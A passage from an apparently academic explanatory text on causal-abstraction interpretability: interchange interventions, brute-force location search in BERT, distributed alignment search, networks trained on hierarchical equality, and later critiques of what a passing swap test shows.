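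3. Assign the largest resulting set to its algorithm, and repeat with the remaining inputs.

In the invented MoNLI graph, B, C and E have the same number of edges. If we take B and C first, the order is D, A, B, C, E, F. With a minimum of 100 per cent, the method stops at A, B, C and D, the same clique as before. With a minimum of 80 per cent, it also accepts E, because eight of the ten pairs among the five examples are joined. Adding F would lower the average to 67 per cent. So the clique measure is the strictest setting of the new method, except that the new graphs include every successful swap and none has to be impactful.

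For addition, Pîslar and colleagues applied the method to layer 7 with minimums of 80, 90, 95 and 100 per cent. At 90 per cent and above, combined models covered more inputs than single algorithms, and the combination of all the algorithms covered the most. At 80 per cent there was no difference.

In another task, GPT-2 small had to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not true and false)". Each of the 64 possible expressions joins two truth values with "and" or "or". Either value may have a "not" in front of it, and so may the whole expression. The researchers considered two ways to solve the task. One works from the inside out, and the other first applies the outer "not" to each part inside the brackets, which also turns "and" into "or" and vice versa.

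At layer 10, with a minimum of 100 per cent, no single algorithm in the comparison covered more than half of the 64 inputs. A combination of two algorithms, one that stores the first truth value as written and one that stores it after applying any "not" in front of it, covered 75 per cent. Another combination covered 88 per cent. With a minimum of 80 per cent, every algorithm covered all the inputs.

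Some of these figures are less impressive when we compare them with a location that has no effect. In half of the 64 expressions, the first truth value doesn't matter, as in "true and false", which is false whatever the first value is. A swap of that value should never change the answer to these 32 expressions, so they form a clique even if the location does nothing. In 16 of the other 32, the first value is true after its "not", and these form a clique for the other algorithm, since they all have the same value for its variable. Together that makes 48 of 64, or exactly 75 per cent. (This assumes that each algorithm is assigned only one set of inputs, as in the paper's own worked example.)

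The 75 per cent coverage is therefore no evidence that the network uses the location. The 88 per cent for the other combination is better evidence, because the same calculation for its two algorithms also gives 75 per cent. The IIA over all 64 inputs is 80 per cent or more, which is also a little above the level of about 75 per cent for these variables at a location that has no effect.

Combined models also bring back the problem of choosing examples after seeing the results, because Pîslar and colleagues used the same swaps to assign the inputs and to calculate the IIA. A rule such as "*x* is at most 3" would be easier to test than a list of inputs. Researchers could derive the rule from half of the 1,000 sums and check whether it predicts the right algorithm for the other half.

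## Finding a variable's location by brute-force search

INFER, the algorithm behind MoNLI, has a variable for the word relation but doesn't specify which part of BERT should hold it. Researchers have to choose a location before they can run a swap. The early studies used brute-force search, testing candidate locations one after another and keeping the one that scored best.

### Too many places to look

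A 12-layer BERT produces a grid of 300 vectors for a pair of sentences with 25 tokens in total. Testing all 300 would be slow but possible, but a variable doesn't have to fill exactly one vector. Each vector consists of 768 units, and any subset of them could be the variable's location. One vector alone has 2⁷⁶⁸ subsets, or about 10²³¹.

Fixing the size of the set still leaves too many sets to test. In 2023 Geiger and colleagues needed 198 seconds to test five sets of units in a BERT vector. They estimated that testing every set of 32 units at that speed would take about 2 × 10⁵⁸ seconds. Even in a small network with 32 units per layer, testing every set of 16 would take about 19 years.

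A very large location doesn't work either. If we swap an entire layer, all later layers work from the source's vectors, and the network returns the source's answer. For INFER, that is the wrong result whenever only one of the two examples contains "not". The location has to include the variable and exclude everything else that affects the answer.

The right location might also differ from one input to the next. With 36 candidate vectors and 2,678 MoNLI examples, there are 36²⁶⁷⁸ ways to assign a vector to each example, a number with more than 4,000 digits.

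### The 2020 search

In 2020 Geiger and colleagues made the problem manageable by assuming that BERT stores the word relation in one of the 36 vectors they had probed (three tokens in each of 12 layers), and that the location is the same for every example.

Fully testing all 36 locations would have taken 258 million swaps, about 7 million per location, which the researchers considered too many. Instead, they ran randomly chosen swaps at each location and made a partial graph of the successful pairs. The graph for the vector above the hypothesis's word in layer 3 showed the most clustering, so they ran the full set of swaps only there.

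The paper doesn't define clustering or say how many random swaps were used. This matters because some of the 36 locations produce large clusters for uninteresting reasons. For example, the top-layer CLS vector determines the label by itself, so swapping it makes BERT give the source's answer for the base example. If both examples contain "not", INFER predicts the same answer, because it reverses the source's word relation in the base just as it did in the source. All the negated examples that BERT labels correctly therefore form a clique at this location, and many of the clique's edges are impactful.

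BERT labelled 90 per cent of the held-out negated examples correctly. At that rate, the clique at the top-layer CLS vector would have about 1,080 members, 11 times as many as the largest one Geiger and colleagues found at layer 3. A search for the largest clique with an impactful edge would therefore have chosen this vector, which is the wrong kind of location because it needs to hold only the final answer. Requiring each clique to include examples both with and without "not" would prevent this, but they required only that both word relations occur.

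### The 2021 search

For each of MQNLI's 14 variables, Geiger and colleagues chose the token positions by hand from the grammar of the sentences:

| Relation between the two sentences' | Token positions tried |
|---|---|
| Single words, such as the object nouns | that word in each sentence |
| Noun phrases, or verbs with their adverbs | the four words involved |
| Verbs together with their objects | the two object quantifiers |
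| Everything after the subject | the two negation slots |
| All of the above | also CLS and the separators |

They tried these positions in the first 11 of the 12 layers. They left out the last layer, where only the CLS vector can affect the output, and this also excluded the vector that holds just the answer.

The search covered 14 variables and 11 layers, which made 154 sets of experiments. Each set took 1.15 hours on average, so the search took about 177 hours, or a little over a week, on one graphics processor. If we count both separator tokens, each single-word relation had 55 candidate locations and each noun phrase relation had 77.

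The 2021 search covered many more locations than the full test in 2020, but used only 1,000 examples. Because the number of swaps grows with the square of the number of examples, using all 10,000 examples in the MQNLI test set would have taken 100 times as long, or about two years.

### What these searches could miss

Both searches looked for a variable in the same place for every input. Suppose BERT stores the objects' relation above the adjective in half of the examples and above the noun in the other half. Swaps at the adjective would work reliably only within the first group, and swaps at the noun only within the second. The search would find a clique containing about half of the examples, even if BERT followed the algorithm on all of them.

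The studies also swapped whole vectors, so a swap could not separate two variables stored in the same vector. If a CLS vector held both the word relation and the presence of "not", a swap would move both, and BERT would return the answer for the source input. Swapping a single vector can also miss a relation that BERT spreads over several vectors.

Choosing positions from the grammar could also misdirect the search, because BERT combines information from all tokens in every layer and doesn't have to store a phrase's meaning above any particular word. The 2021 search for the relation between the verb-object pairs didn't include positions above the verbs. A year later, the group trained BERT to store that relation above the premise's verb.

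The search also assumes, as constructive abstraction requires, that variables don't share units. If two variables in BERT do share units, no grouping of units can separate them.

For these reasons, a poor result from the search is weak evidence that BERT lacks a variable. A good result can also mislead, because the researchers reported only the best location for each variable. Suppose we test 55 useless locations with 100 swaps each, and every swap has a 50 per cent chance of success. The highest-scoring location will typically succeed on about 61 swaps, even though it is no better than the others.

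The 2021 study used a million swaps per location, which makes a lucky result much less likely. But all of the swaps came from the same 1,000 examples, which Geiger and colleagues used both to choose the location and to measure its clique.

Even so, the number of locations probably doesn't explain the best result, the clique of 383 examples for the object noun phrases. The subject noun phrases had just as many candidate locations, but their largest clique had 67 examples. The BiLSTM's largest clique for any variable had 25 examples, although that network had at most six layers and therefore fewer candidate locations.

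### Learning the location instead

In 2023 Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which drops the assumption that each variable has its own units. It also replaces the search through sets of units with gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks.

DAS treats a vector as a point in a space with one axis per unit. We can describe the same point with a different set of axes by rotating the space. Each new coordinate is then a mixture of many units, and a variable that was spread over all of them may end up in just a few coordinates. The method has five steps:

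1. Choose a vector, such as the one above CLS in layer 9, and decide how many coordinates each variable gets.
2. Run the network on the source and the base, and rotate both vectors.
3. Replace the variable's coordinates in the base's rotated vector with those from the source's.
4. Rotate the result back, put it into the base's run, and let the network finish.
5. Compare the output with the algorithm's answer for that swap, and adjust the rotation to reduce the error.

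Write *b* and *s* for the two vectors and *R* for the rotation. The vector that goes back into the network is

*R*⁻¹( *P*₀*Rb* + *P*₁*Rs* )

where *P*₁ keeps the variable's coordinates and sets the others to zero, and *P*₀ does the reverse. DAS repeats these steps over thousands of pairs. The error is the same as in interchange intervention training, but there it changes the network's weights. DAS leaves the network as it is and changes only *R*.

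### An example with two units

Geiger and colleagues illustrated DAS with another small "and" network, again with inputs of 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden units are:

- *h1* = 0.94 × first input − 0.34 × second input
- *h2* = 0.34 × first input + 0.94 × second input

The network returns "true" if *h1* + *h2* is greater than 1.8. Two true inputs give 1.88, and every other combination gives 1.28 or less, so the network is always right.

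We want to find where the network stores the first input. Let the base be (false, true). If we take the first input from a source where it is true, the algorithm has two true inputs and returns "true". The table gives the network's total after each swap, for two sources whose first input is true.

| What we swap | Source (true, true) | Source (true, false) |
|---|---|---|
| *h1* | 1.54, false | 1.88, true |
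| *h2* | 0.94, false | 0.00, false |
| Both units | 1.88, true | 1.28, false |
| Rotated coordinate *y1* | 1.88, true | 1.88, true |

Each of the first three choices fails at least once, and there are no other sets of units to try. Someone using brute-force search would conclude that the network doesn't store the first input separately.

The last row uses a rotation of 20 degrees, which gives two new coordinates:

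- *y1* = 0.94 × *h1* + 0.34 × *h2*
- *y2* = −0.34 × *h1* + 0.94 × *h2*

Substituting the formulas for *h1* and *h2* shows that *y1* equals the first input and *y2* the second. With the source (true, false), the rotated vectors are (0, 1) for the base and (1, 0) for the source. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1). Rotating this back gives *h1* = 0.60 and *h2* = 1.28, which add to 1.88.

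The failure of *h1* is easy to overlook because only one of its 16 possible swaps, the one in the table, fails. All 16 swaps of *y1* succeed.

### MoNLI again

The researchers then returned to MoNLI with a new BERT, trained until it answered every example correctly. They applied DAS only to CLS vectors. Rotating one 768-unit vector requires a matrix of about 590,000 numbers, but rotating all the vectors in a layer together would have required about 15.4 billion.

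They tested three hypotheses about what the vector contains, and compared DAS with two methods that swap ordinary units. One was a small brute-force search. The other started from the rotation that DAS had learned and replaced each direction with a single unit that matched it closely. The table gives the share of successful swaps, using the best of three settings for the number of coordinates for DAS and the best layer for the other methods.

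| Hypothesis | DAS, layer 7 | DAS, layer 9 | DAS, layer 11 | Brute force | Closest single units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word relation and negation | 67% | 100% | 92% | 60% | 51% |
| Word relation only | 91% | 100% | 100% | 64% | 47% |
| Identity of one word | 89% | 96% | 93% | 54% | 50% |

In layer 9, DAS found 256 directions for the word relation and another 256 for negation, and every swap gave the answer INFER predicts. Both variables were in the same vector, so swapping the whole vector could not have separated them.

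The comparison with brute force is less informative than it seems, because the search tried only five blocks of neighbouring units in each layer, and the order of units in a BERT vector has no meaning. Its nine scores are also identical to those in the same paper's table for a different task, so one set may be a copying mistake. The scores for the closest single units are about what guessing would give, which is better evidence that the variables don't line up with individual units.

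The perfect scores also need some caution. They come from the same swaps that DAS used to learn the rotation, and the researchers reported the best of three runs. (A method with this much freedom can also find a variable that the network doesn't really use, as later critics argued.)

Geiger and colleagues also used DAS to examine what the representation of the word relation contained. They kept the first rotation fixed and learned a second one within the directions for the relation, so that swapping half of those directions would act like swapping the identity of a single word. In layer 9, 97 to 98 per cent of these swaps succeeded. They concluded that the vector held the two words separately, in a kind of "data structure", rather than the relation between them.

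This is a serious problem for the claim that BERT stores *lexrel*, but it isn't quite conclusive. To avoid unclear cases such as "car" and "tree", the researchers always chose a replacement word that was broader or narrower than the premise's word, so the right answer depends only on whether the replacement is broader or narrower. Directions that recorded only whether a word is general or specific might produce the right answer for many of these swaps without identifying the word.

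The retest also does not directly check the 2020 result, which came from a different BERT and a different location, but it makes the 2020 interpretation less likely. It would be a little surprising if one BERT had already combined the two words into a relation in layer 3 when another still keeps them apart in layer 9. When the researchers ran the same test on networks that judge equality, however, they could not split the relation into its parts.

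### How researchers search now

DAS still leaves some brute-force search, because someone has to choose the vector and the number of coordinates. For most tasks in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tried a few hand-picked token positions in every layer. They compared several ways of choosing what to swap within each vector. One method uses gradient descent to learn which of the ordinary units to include, which avoids testing the 2⁷⁶⁸ sets one by one.

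They also let the location vary between inputs. In multiple-choice questions, for example, they searched the hidden states above the letter of the correct answer, wherever it appeared in the prompt.

The table shows some of their results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Each entry gives the average success rate over all layers, followed by the best layer's rate in brackets.

| What is swapped | Position of the correct choice | Letter of the correct choice | Carried 1 in addition |
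|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 46% (68%) | 77% (100%) | 35% (45%) |
| Learned set of units | 66% (73%) | 86% (100%) | 47% (58%) |
| DAS directions | 77% (91%) | 94% (100%) | 54% (65%) |

DAS did best overall, which Mueller and colleagues expected because only DAS uses the algorithm's answers to guide how it builds its directions. Sparse autoencoders, which represent a vector as a combination of many learned features, did no better than ordinary units. In the column for the letter, swapping the whole vector works as well as DAS in the best layer, which is why it is useful to report the average too.

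The low scores for the carried 1, the variable that records whether the last digits of two numbers add up to ten or more, are hard to interpret, which is a long-standing problem with failed searches. Mueller and colleagues found that the scores in Gemma 2, another model they tested, were no better than chance. They suggested that the models may not have this variable at all, or may store it in a form that a rotation can't isolate.

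Researchers have since tried more flexible methods. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) reported on a public competition based on the benchmark, in which one team added non-linear functions to DAS. This raised the average success rate in Llama 3.1 from 58 to 70 per cent for the country that a city belongs to. For the carried 1, the simpler of the team's two methods scored 53 per cent, no better than ordinary DAS. Arad and colleagues warned that such a flexible method may itself learn to compute the variable, so a higher score isn't enough to show that the model uses it.

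Researchers were still using both learned directions and whole-vector swaps in 2026. Doan and colleagues used DAS, while Merin swapped whole vectors in every layer at once on the linked equations, which largely avoided having to choose a location. If the answer doesn't change after such a swap, the researcher can rule out that the value was in another layer or another part of the vector at the positions tested.

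## Networks trained on hierarchical equality

The group also studied a task that requires no knowledge of words or numbers. A network receives four objects, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, in two pairs. It should answer "true" if both pairs contain equal objects or both contain different ones, and "false" otherwise. As a formula, the answer is (*w* = *x*) = (*y* = *z*). There are four cases:

| Objects | Left pair | Right pair | Answer |
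|---|---|---|---|
| A A, B B | equal | equal | true |
| A B, C D | different | different | true |
| A A, B C | equal | different | false |
| A B, C C | different | equal | false |

Researchers call the task hierarchical equality because its final step compares the results of two earlier comparisons. If the four cases are equally common, seeing one pair alone does not help predict the answer.

### Why equality was disputed

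Anyone who has learned what "same" means can apply it to objects they have never seen, so psychologists have long used equality to study abstract thought. In 1983 David Premack suggested that judging relations between relations, as in the hierarchical task, might be a kind of symbolic abstraction that only language makes possible.

The evidence from animals and children is mixed. In *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) pointed out that bees learn to match identical stimuli in a few trials, while preschool children struggle with a task that looks similar. In a 1997 experiment, chimpanzees solved a hierarchical task only if they had already learned simple same/different judgements. Some researchers took success on such tasks as evidence of a mental symbol for "same". Geiger and colleagues objected that bees and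 newborn babies would then have such symbols too, and that having them wouldn't explain why some equality tasks are much harder than others.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued around 2000 that standard neural networks could not learn equality in a general form and needed built-in symbolic operations. Geiger and colleagues accepted his experimental results but attributed them to how the experimenters had represented the objects. Suppose each object has its own input unit, which is 1 when the object is present and 0 otherwise. If an object never occurs in training, its unit stays at 0, and training never changes the weights attached to it. When the object appears in a test, the network uses weights that still have their random starting values. Vectors of random numbers avoid this problem, because every object uses all the units.

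### Learning equality from examples

In their simplest experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units to judge whether two objects were the same. Each object was a vector of ten random numbers, and no object in the test had appeared in training. They also tried vectors pretrained to encode 3, 5 or 10 yes/no properties, such as being blue.

They then gave networks the hierarchical task. The table shows roughly how many training examples the networks needed to reach near-perfect or top accuracy.

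| Task and network | Training examples |
|---|---|
| Simple equality, one hidden layer | over 1,000 |
| Hierarchical equality, one hidden layer | nearly 100,000 |
| Hierarchical equality, two hidden layers | over 20,000 |
| Hierarchical equality, two hidden layers, pretrained vectors | over 10,000 |
| Hierarchical equality, reusing a simple equality network | up to 2,000 |

The researchers wanted to know whether such networks could learn equality at all, so they plotted averages over 20 runs with the best settings they found. The results show that they can, which counts against the claim that networks need built-in symbols to do so. The results are less convincing as a model of human learning, because people in similar experiments get far fewer examples, typically dozens to hundreds.

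A recurrent network also learned to produce sequences of the form ABA with new objects, without seeing any incorrect sequences in training. This took tens of thousands of training examples, and pretrained vectors didn't help.

### One network used three times

For the last row of the table, Geiger and colleagues took a network they had trained only on simple equality and applied it three times. They ran it on the left pair and on the right pair, which gave two hidden vectors, and then on those two vectors as if they were a new pair of objects.

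This arrangement scored above chance without any training on the hierarchical task. It did well in the two cases where the answer is "false" but poorly where the answer is "true". Two pairs of unequal items, such as A B and C D, remained the hardest case even after further training.

The researchers' hand-built network for simple equality suggests a reason. Its hidden units hold the differences between the two objects, which are all zero when the objects are equal. Two equal pairs therefore produce identical hidden vectors. Two different pairs usually don't, because A differs from B in other ways than C differs from D. If the network then compares these vectors as it would compare objects, it wrongly answers that the pairs disagree. (This doesn't explain the low initial accuracy on two equal pairs. Perhaps the trained network's hidden vectors for equal pairs also vary.)

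Geiger and colleagues acknowledged a more basic limitation of this design: it presupposes the hierarchy instead of learning it from the data. They decided which objects the network should compare first and what it should do with the results. The ordinary network with two hidden layers wasn't given this structure, so it may have learned the hierarchy itself, but its accuracy can't show whether it did.

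### When the interventions began

The behavioural study, published in *Psychological Review* in 2022, included no interchange interventions, even in its May 2022 version. In that version, Geiger and colleagues cited the BERT studies as evidence that networks can use symbolic variables. They added that an advocate of symbols could probably claim the same of the equality networks, but they didn't test this claim.

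Geiger and colleagues' 2022 training experiments didn't cover equality either. Geiger's slides for a Stanford course that year, *Tree-Structured Algorithms as Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, show a swap in an equality network, but only as an illustration without success rates. The first full analysis appears to be in the 2023 paper that introduced DAS, the method that learns which directions in a vector to swap.

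### One swap by hand

The high-level model has two Boolean variables, one for each pair. *Left* is true if *w* = *x*, and *right* is true if *y* = *z*. The model returns "true" if the two variables have the same value.

In a later tutorial, *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, Geiger used B B, C D as the base and A B, C C as the source:

1. In the base, *left* is true and *right* is false, so the answer is "false".
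2. In the source, *left* is false.
3. If we set *left* to false in the base, both variables are false, and the answer becomes "true".

The source's own answer is also "false", so a network can't pass this test by keeping the base's answer or by copying the source's.

Many other swaps are less informative. If *left* is true half the time, half of all swaps should leave the output unchanged, so a location with no effect scores 50 per cent, as it does on MoNLI.

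Swapping a location that holds only the final answer also gives the correct output half the time. The swap produces the source's answer, which is correct only when the base and the source have the same value for *right*, as they do in half of cases.

A lecture from the course CS221M recommends choosing impactful pairs, those for which the intervention should change the answer. In hierarchical equality, these are the pairs in which the variable differs between base and source, because changing one relation always reverses the answer. An interchange intervention accuracy of 88 per cent on random pairs can correspond to only 76 per cent on the impactful ones.

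### A network built to pass

Geiger also built a network by hand that follows the high-level model. Each object is a vector of two numbers. Four units in the first layer record the differences between *w* and *x*, and another four record the differences between *y* and *z*. Write *L* for the total size of the differences in the left pair and *R* for the total in the right pair. The later layers compute

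|*L* − *R*| − 0.999999 × (*L* + *R*)

and the network answers "false" if the result is positive. If both pairs are equal, the result is zero. If only the left pair differs, *R* is zero and the result is a tiny positive number, 0.000001 × *L*. If both pairs differ, the result is negative unless one difference is vastly smaller than the other.

Geiger tested 2,048 swaps of the left four units, the right four or all eight, and the network scored 100 per cent. This alignment is easy to find because each relation has its own units, which need not be true of a trained network.

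### The 2023 analysis

In 2023, Geiger and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on 1.92 million random examples. Each object was a vector of 4 numbers in networks with 16 units per layer, and 8 numbers in networks with 32. The networks were fully connected, with no built-in separation between the pairs, and answered every example correctly, including new ones.

The researchers then tested three high-level models. The first stores both equality relations, the second stores only the left relation, and the third stores only the identity of the first object and leaves all the comparisons for the final step. All three solve the task, so only interventions can tell them apart.

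The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy in per cent. Each group of three numbers is for layers 1, 2 and 3. The second column shows how many rotated coordinates DAS could use for each variable.

| Units per layer | Coordinates | Both relations | Left relation only | First object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 88, 51, 50 | 85, 54, 50 | 51, 52, 50 |
| 16 | 2 | 97, 54, 50 | 85, 55, 50 | 50, 52, 51 |
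| 16 | 8 | 100, 57, 50 | 90, 56, 50 | 52, 53, 51 |
| 32 | 2 | 93, 63, 49 | 92, 65, 50 | 52, 55, 52 |
| 32 | 4 | 97, 63, 49 | 94, 65, 50 | 51, 55, 52 |
| 32 | 16 | 99, 67, 53 | 99, 65, 50 | 49, 55, 52 |
| Brute-force search | – | 60, 56, 52 | 64, 64, 57 | 50, 51, 54 |
| Closest single units | – | 73, 56, 48 | 60, 50, 49 | 46, 47, 48 |

Results were best for both relations in layer 1, at 100 per cent for the smaller network and 99 per cent for the larger one. So these networks learned the hierarchy on their own, at least in the sense that the two relations have separate causal effects on the answer.

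By layer 3, the scores for the relations are close to 50 per cent, probably because the network has already combined the two relations and kept only the final answer. Layer 2 seems to be partway through that process, especially in the larger network.

The relations don't line up with individual units. The closest single units reached 73 per cent for both relations, which means they passed fewer than half of the swaps that should change the answer (assuming they passed all the others). The brute-force search did even worse in that layer, with 60 per cent, although the closest single units were among the sets that an exhaustive search would have covered. It missed them because, as on MoNLI, it tried only blocks of neighbouring units. (These are also the nine scores that may be a copying mistake.)

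Like the MoNLI scores, these were measured on the same swaps that DAS used to learn the rotation, and each is the best of three runs. But overfitting is much less of a concern here, because a rotation of 16 units has only 120 adjustable numbers and the researchers fitted it to 640,000 swaps. For BERT, they fitted a rotation with almost 295,000 adjustable numbers to at most 24,000 swaps.

They also applied DAS to untrained networks, which solve the task only at chance level. DAS raised the accuracy of the swaps only when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16 input numbers, apparently because a very large random network contains more structure that DAS can use. The trained networks had only 16 or 32 units per layer, so this control supports the high scores in layer 1, but the same scores would be weaker evidence in a much larger network.

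In the table, DAS with eight coordinates in the 16-unit network scored 100 per cent for both relations but only 90 per cent for the left relation alone. This is odd because the test for both relations included swaps of just one relation, so the eight coordinates DAS found for *left* in that test should have scored close to 100 per cent in the left-only test too. DAS must have missed a good solution there, presumably because gradient descent got stuck. A low DAS score therefore does not prove that a network lacks a variable.

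### A relation or two stored objects?

A high score for the left relation doesn't show that the network has computed it, because swapping separate copies of *w* and *x* would give the same results, as in the adding network.

To check for this, the researchers repeated the second search they had used on MoNLI. Within the directions for the left relation, they looked for a set half as large that would act like the identity of the first object.

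Suppose the base is A A, C C and the source is B B, D E. If we take only the first object from the source, the base becomes B A, C C, and the answer changes from "true" to "false". If we take the left relation instead, the answer stays "true", because both left pairs are equal. Both kinds of swap could succeed if the network stored separate copies of the objects, but if it stored only the relation, there would be no copy of the first object to replace.

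The identity swaps succeeded in 50 or 51 per cent of cases in all six settings in the table, about the rate expected by chance. On MoNLI, almost all identity swaps had succeeded. Geiger and colleagues concluded that the equality networks, unlike BERT, encode an abstract relation.

Four of the six settings are less informative because the smaller set has only one or two directions, too few to hold a complete object of four or eight numbers. The other two, with eight coordinates in the smaller network and 16 in the larger, have just enough room for one object, and they also scored 51 per cent.

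DAS might have missed the objects, as it missed a good solution for the left relation. But the direct search for the first object, which could use any part of layer 1, also scored no higher than 52 per cent in that layer. If the objects were there in a form that a rotation could isolate, DAS would have had to miss them in every setting of both tests. That seems unlikely. (Later researchers have also tested equality networks with non-linear maps instead of rotations.)

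The network most plausibly compares the two objects in each pair very early, combining them by the output of its first hidden layer. BERT, by contrast, apparently still kept the two words apart in layer 9 of 12. This may be because BERT had learned to preserve words during its original training, whereas the equality networks needed an object's identity only for the comparison.

"Abstract equality relation" may still be too strong a description of what layer 1 contains. In Geiger's hand-built network, the first layer holds the differences between the objects, which carry more information than whether the objects are equal but don't identify them. This network would also fail the identity swap from A A, C C to B A, C C, because the left units are all zero in both the base and the source, and exchanging them can't make the left pair different. Failing the identity test therefore doesn't show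 that a network keeps only whether the objects in each pair are equal.

The trained networks may store something similar. One coordinate per relation was enough for 88 per cent in the 16-unit network, so a single number for each pair can hold much of the relevant information. That number could be the approximate size of the difference between the two objects, which later layers would treat as zero or not zero.

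There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that the networks compute exact equality. In the behavioural study, Geiger and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer can't classify every possible pair correctly if it labels a pair equal only when "equal" gets the higher score. Small changes to the input produce only small changes in the scores, so a network that labels a pair of identical objects equal must also label some almost identical pairs equal.

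The same argument applies to the networks from 2023, whose outputs also change continuously with their inputs. They can match the high-level model on random objects because two different random vectors are rarely close together. If a source contained the pair (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5000001), the high-level model would set *left* to false, but a trained network would probably treat the two vectors as equal.

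## Later objections to what a passing test shows

The equality networks passed the swap test almost perfectly once distributed alignment search (DAS) had found the right rotation. Researchers have since questioned how much such a result proves. Some of the objections apply only to learned maps such as the rotation, which the studies from 2020 to 2022 didn't use, but others apply to any swap.

### A map that can fit any algorithm

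DAS can only rotate the space of vectors before a swap, though the formal definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied what happens without it. They allowed any reversible map, meaning any function that turns a layer's vector into another with the same number of entries and can be undone. As in DAS, the swap happens after the map is applied and before it is undone.

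They proved that every algorithm for a task then passes the test perfectly on every network that meets five conditions:

1. We could list all the possible inputs one by one, as we can with texts or digital images.
2. Different inputs always produce different vectors, in every layer.
3. In every layer, there is some vector that leads to each possible answer.
4. The network has enough layers and units to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
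5. The network solves the task.

The proof assigns each input's vector a code number and writes that number into every coordinate. Suppose the base has the code 17 and the source has the code 42. With two coordinates, their vectors become (17, 17) and (42, 42), and swapping the first coordinate gives (42, 17). No input produces this combination, so we can choose which vector it turns back into. We choose one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer for this base and source. The third condition guarantees that such a vector exists.

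The map is then a huge lookup table of the algorithm's answers. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each answer, so how it solves the task doesn't matter. Sutter and colleagues called this a form of extreme overfitting. Their theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of swaps.

### The equality networks again

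To find out what researchers can learn in practice, Sutter and colleagues trained new equality networks with three hidden layers of 16 units. They tested the same three high-level models that Geiger and colleagues tested in 2023, which store both equality relations, the left relation only, or the first object. They compared three ways of swapping. The first used ordinary units, selected one at a time by how much each improved the result. The second used a rotation, as in DAS, and the third used a small reversible neural network as the map. They fitted each map to 1.28 million swaps and tested it on 10,000 new ones.

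Ordinary units generally did worst. The rotation gave the same pattern as in 2023, with much lower scores for the relations in layer 3 than in the earlier layers. The replication is useful because the 2023 scores came from the same swaps that DAS had used to learn the rotation.

The reversible network gave near-perfect scores for the relations in every layer. Layer 3 evidently contains enough information besides the final answer for a flexible map to use, although the 2023 results had suggested that it kept only the answer. When Sutter and colleagues ran 1.28 million inputs through a trained network, no two produced the same hidden vector.

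The model that stores the first object still scored about 50 per cent with every map, although the theorem suggests that a perfect map exists. The reversible network scored over 99 per cent when it had to memorise 1,000 swaps, but never above 55 per cent when it had to fit all 1.28 million. Sutter and colleagues concluded that the network was too small to learn the complicated map in their proof.

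They also measured distances between vectors. In the first hidden layer, the closest vectors with different equality relations were about 19 times as far apart as the closest ones with the same relations, compared with only about twice as far apart in the inputs. The network apparently moves inputs close together if they differ only in which objects they contain. This supports the 2023 conclusion that these networks mostly keep the relations and not the objects.

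The results for untrained networks are more worrying. With the most complex map, the model with both relations scored over 80 per cent in layer 1 of a network with random weights, where a location with no effect would score about 50. Such a network can't solve the task, so it doesn't meet the theorem's fifth condition. The score doesn't measure this failure, because every test run includes a swap. Probably the first layer still contains the input numbers in scrambled form, and the map itself learns to compare the objects.

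Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in Pythia, a family of open language models. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", Pythia should continue with "Juana". The high-level model of this task has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible map, this high-level model scored 100 per cent in untrained Pythia models of every size they tested.

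### Two checks on the map

In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues knew which algorithm the network used. Its inputs were three pairs of objects, and the answer was "true" if the middle pair was equal and at least one of the outer pairs was too. They considered two algorithms:

- **And-Or-And** checks whether the left and middle pairs are both equal and whether the middle and right pairs are both equal. It returns "true" if either check succeeds.
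- **And-Or** checks whether the middle pair is equal and whether at least one outer pair is equal. It returns "true" if both checks succeed.

They used interchange intervention training, the Stanford group's 2022 method, to train two networks, one to follow each algorithm. Then they tested each network for both algorithms. The table gives the approximate scores for the layer trained to store the variables.

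| Network trained to follow | Type of swap | And-Or-And | And-Or |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | ordinary units or rotation | 100% | 75% |
| And-Or-And | reversible network | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| And-Or | ordinary units or rotation | 65% | 100% |
| And-Or | reversible network | 100% | 100% |

The simpler swaps identified the right algorithm both times, but the flexible map could hardly distinguish the two algorithms. However, the experiment favours the simpler swaps, because training had put each variable into its own units.

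The other check was to test the maps on Pythia with names that were not in their training examples. The flexible map then failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model but still scored 100 per cent on the trained one. A rotation also scored fairly well on the trained model. A map that has only memorised its training examples fails on new names, so tests like this can expose much of the problem.

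A rotation may miss a variable that the network stores in a non-linear form, while a more flexible map may produce one that the network doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to choose between these risks and recommended deciding case by case how flexible the map should be.

### Swaps without a learned map

The theorem doesn't undermine the studies from 2020 to 2022 in the same way. Geiger and colleagues copied whole vectors unchanged, so they had no map that could have learned the algorithm's answers. A high score is also harder to reach this way, as the results for ordinary units in the equality networks show.

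The researchers still chose the location from dozens of candidates, and they chose the examples in each clique after seeing which swaps had succeeded. There are about 10¹⁸¹ ways to choose 98 examples from MoNLI's 2,678. The freedom to choose examples is less dangerous than a flexible map because leaving out an example can hide a failed swap but can't turn it into a success. It can still mislead, since even a location with no effect produces large cliques.

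### When several algorithms pass

More than one algorithm may pass the test even without a learned map. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check huge numbers of possible explanations. Their main example was "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true.

In one later study, researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each and tested two algorithms against it. Leaving out redundant matches, they found 159 ways to match an algorithm's variables to the network's units that passed every interchange intervention, including some for each algorithm.

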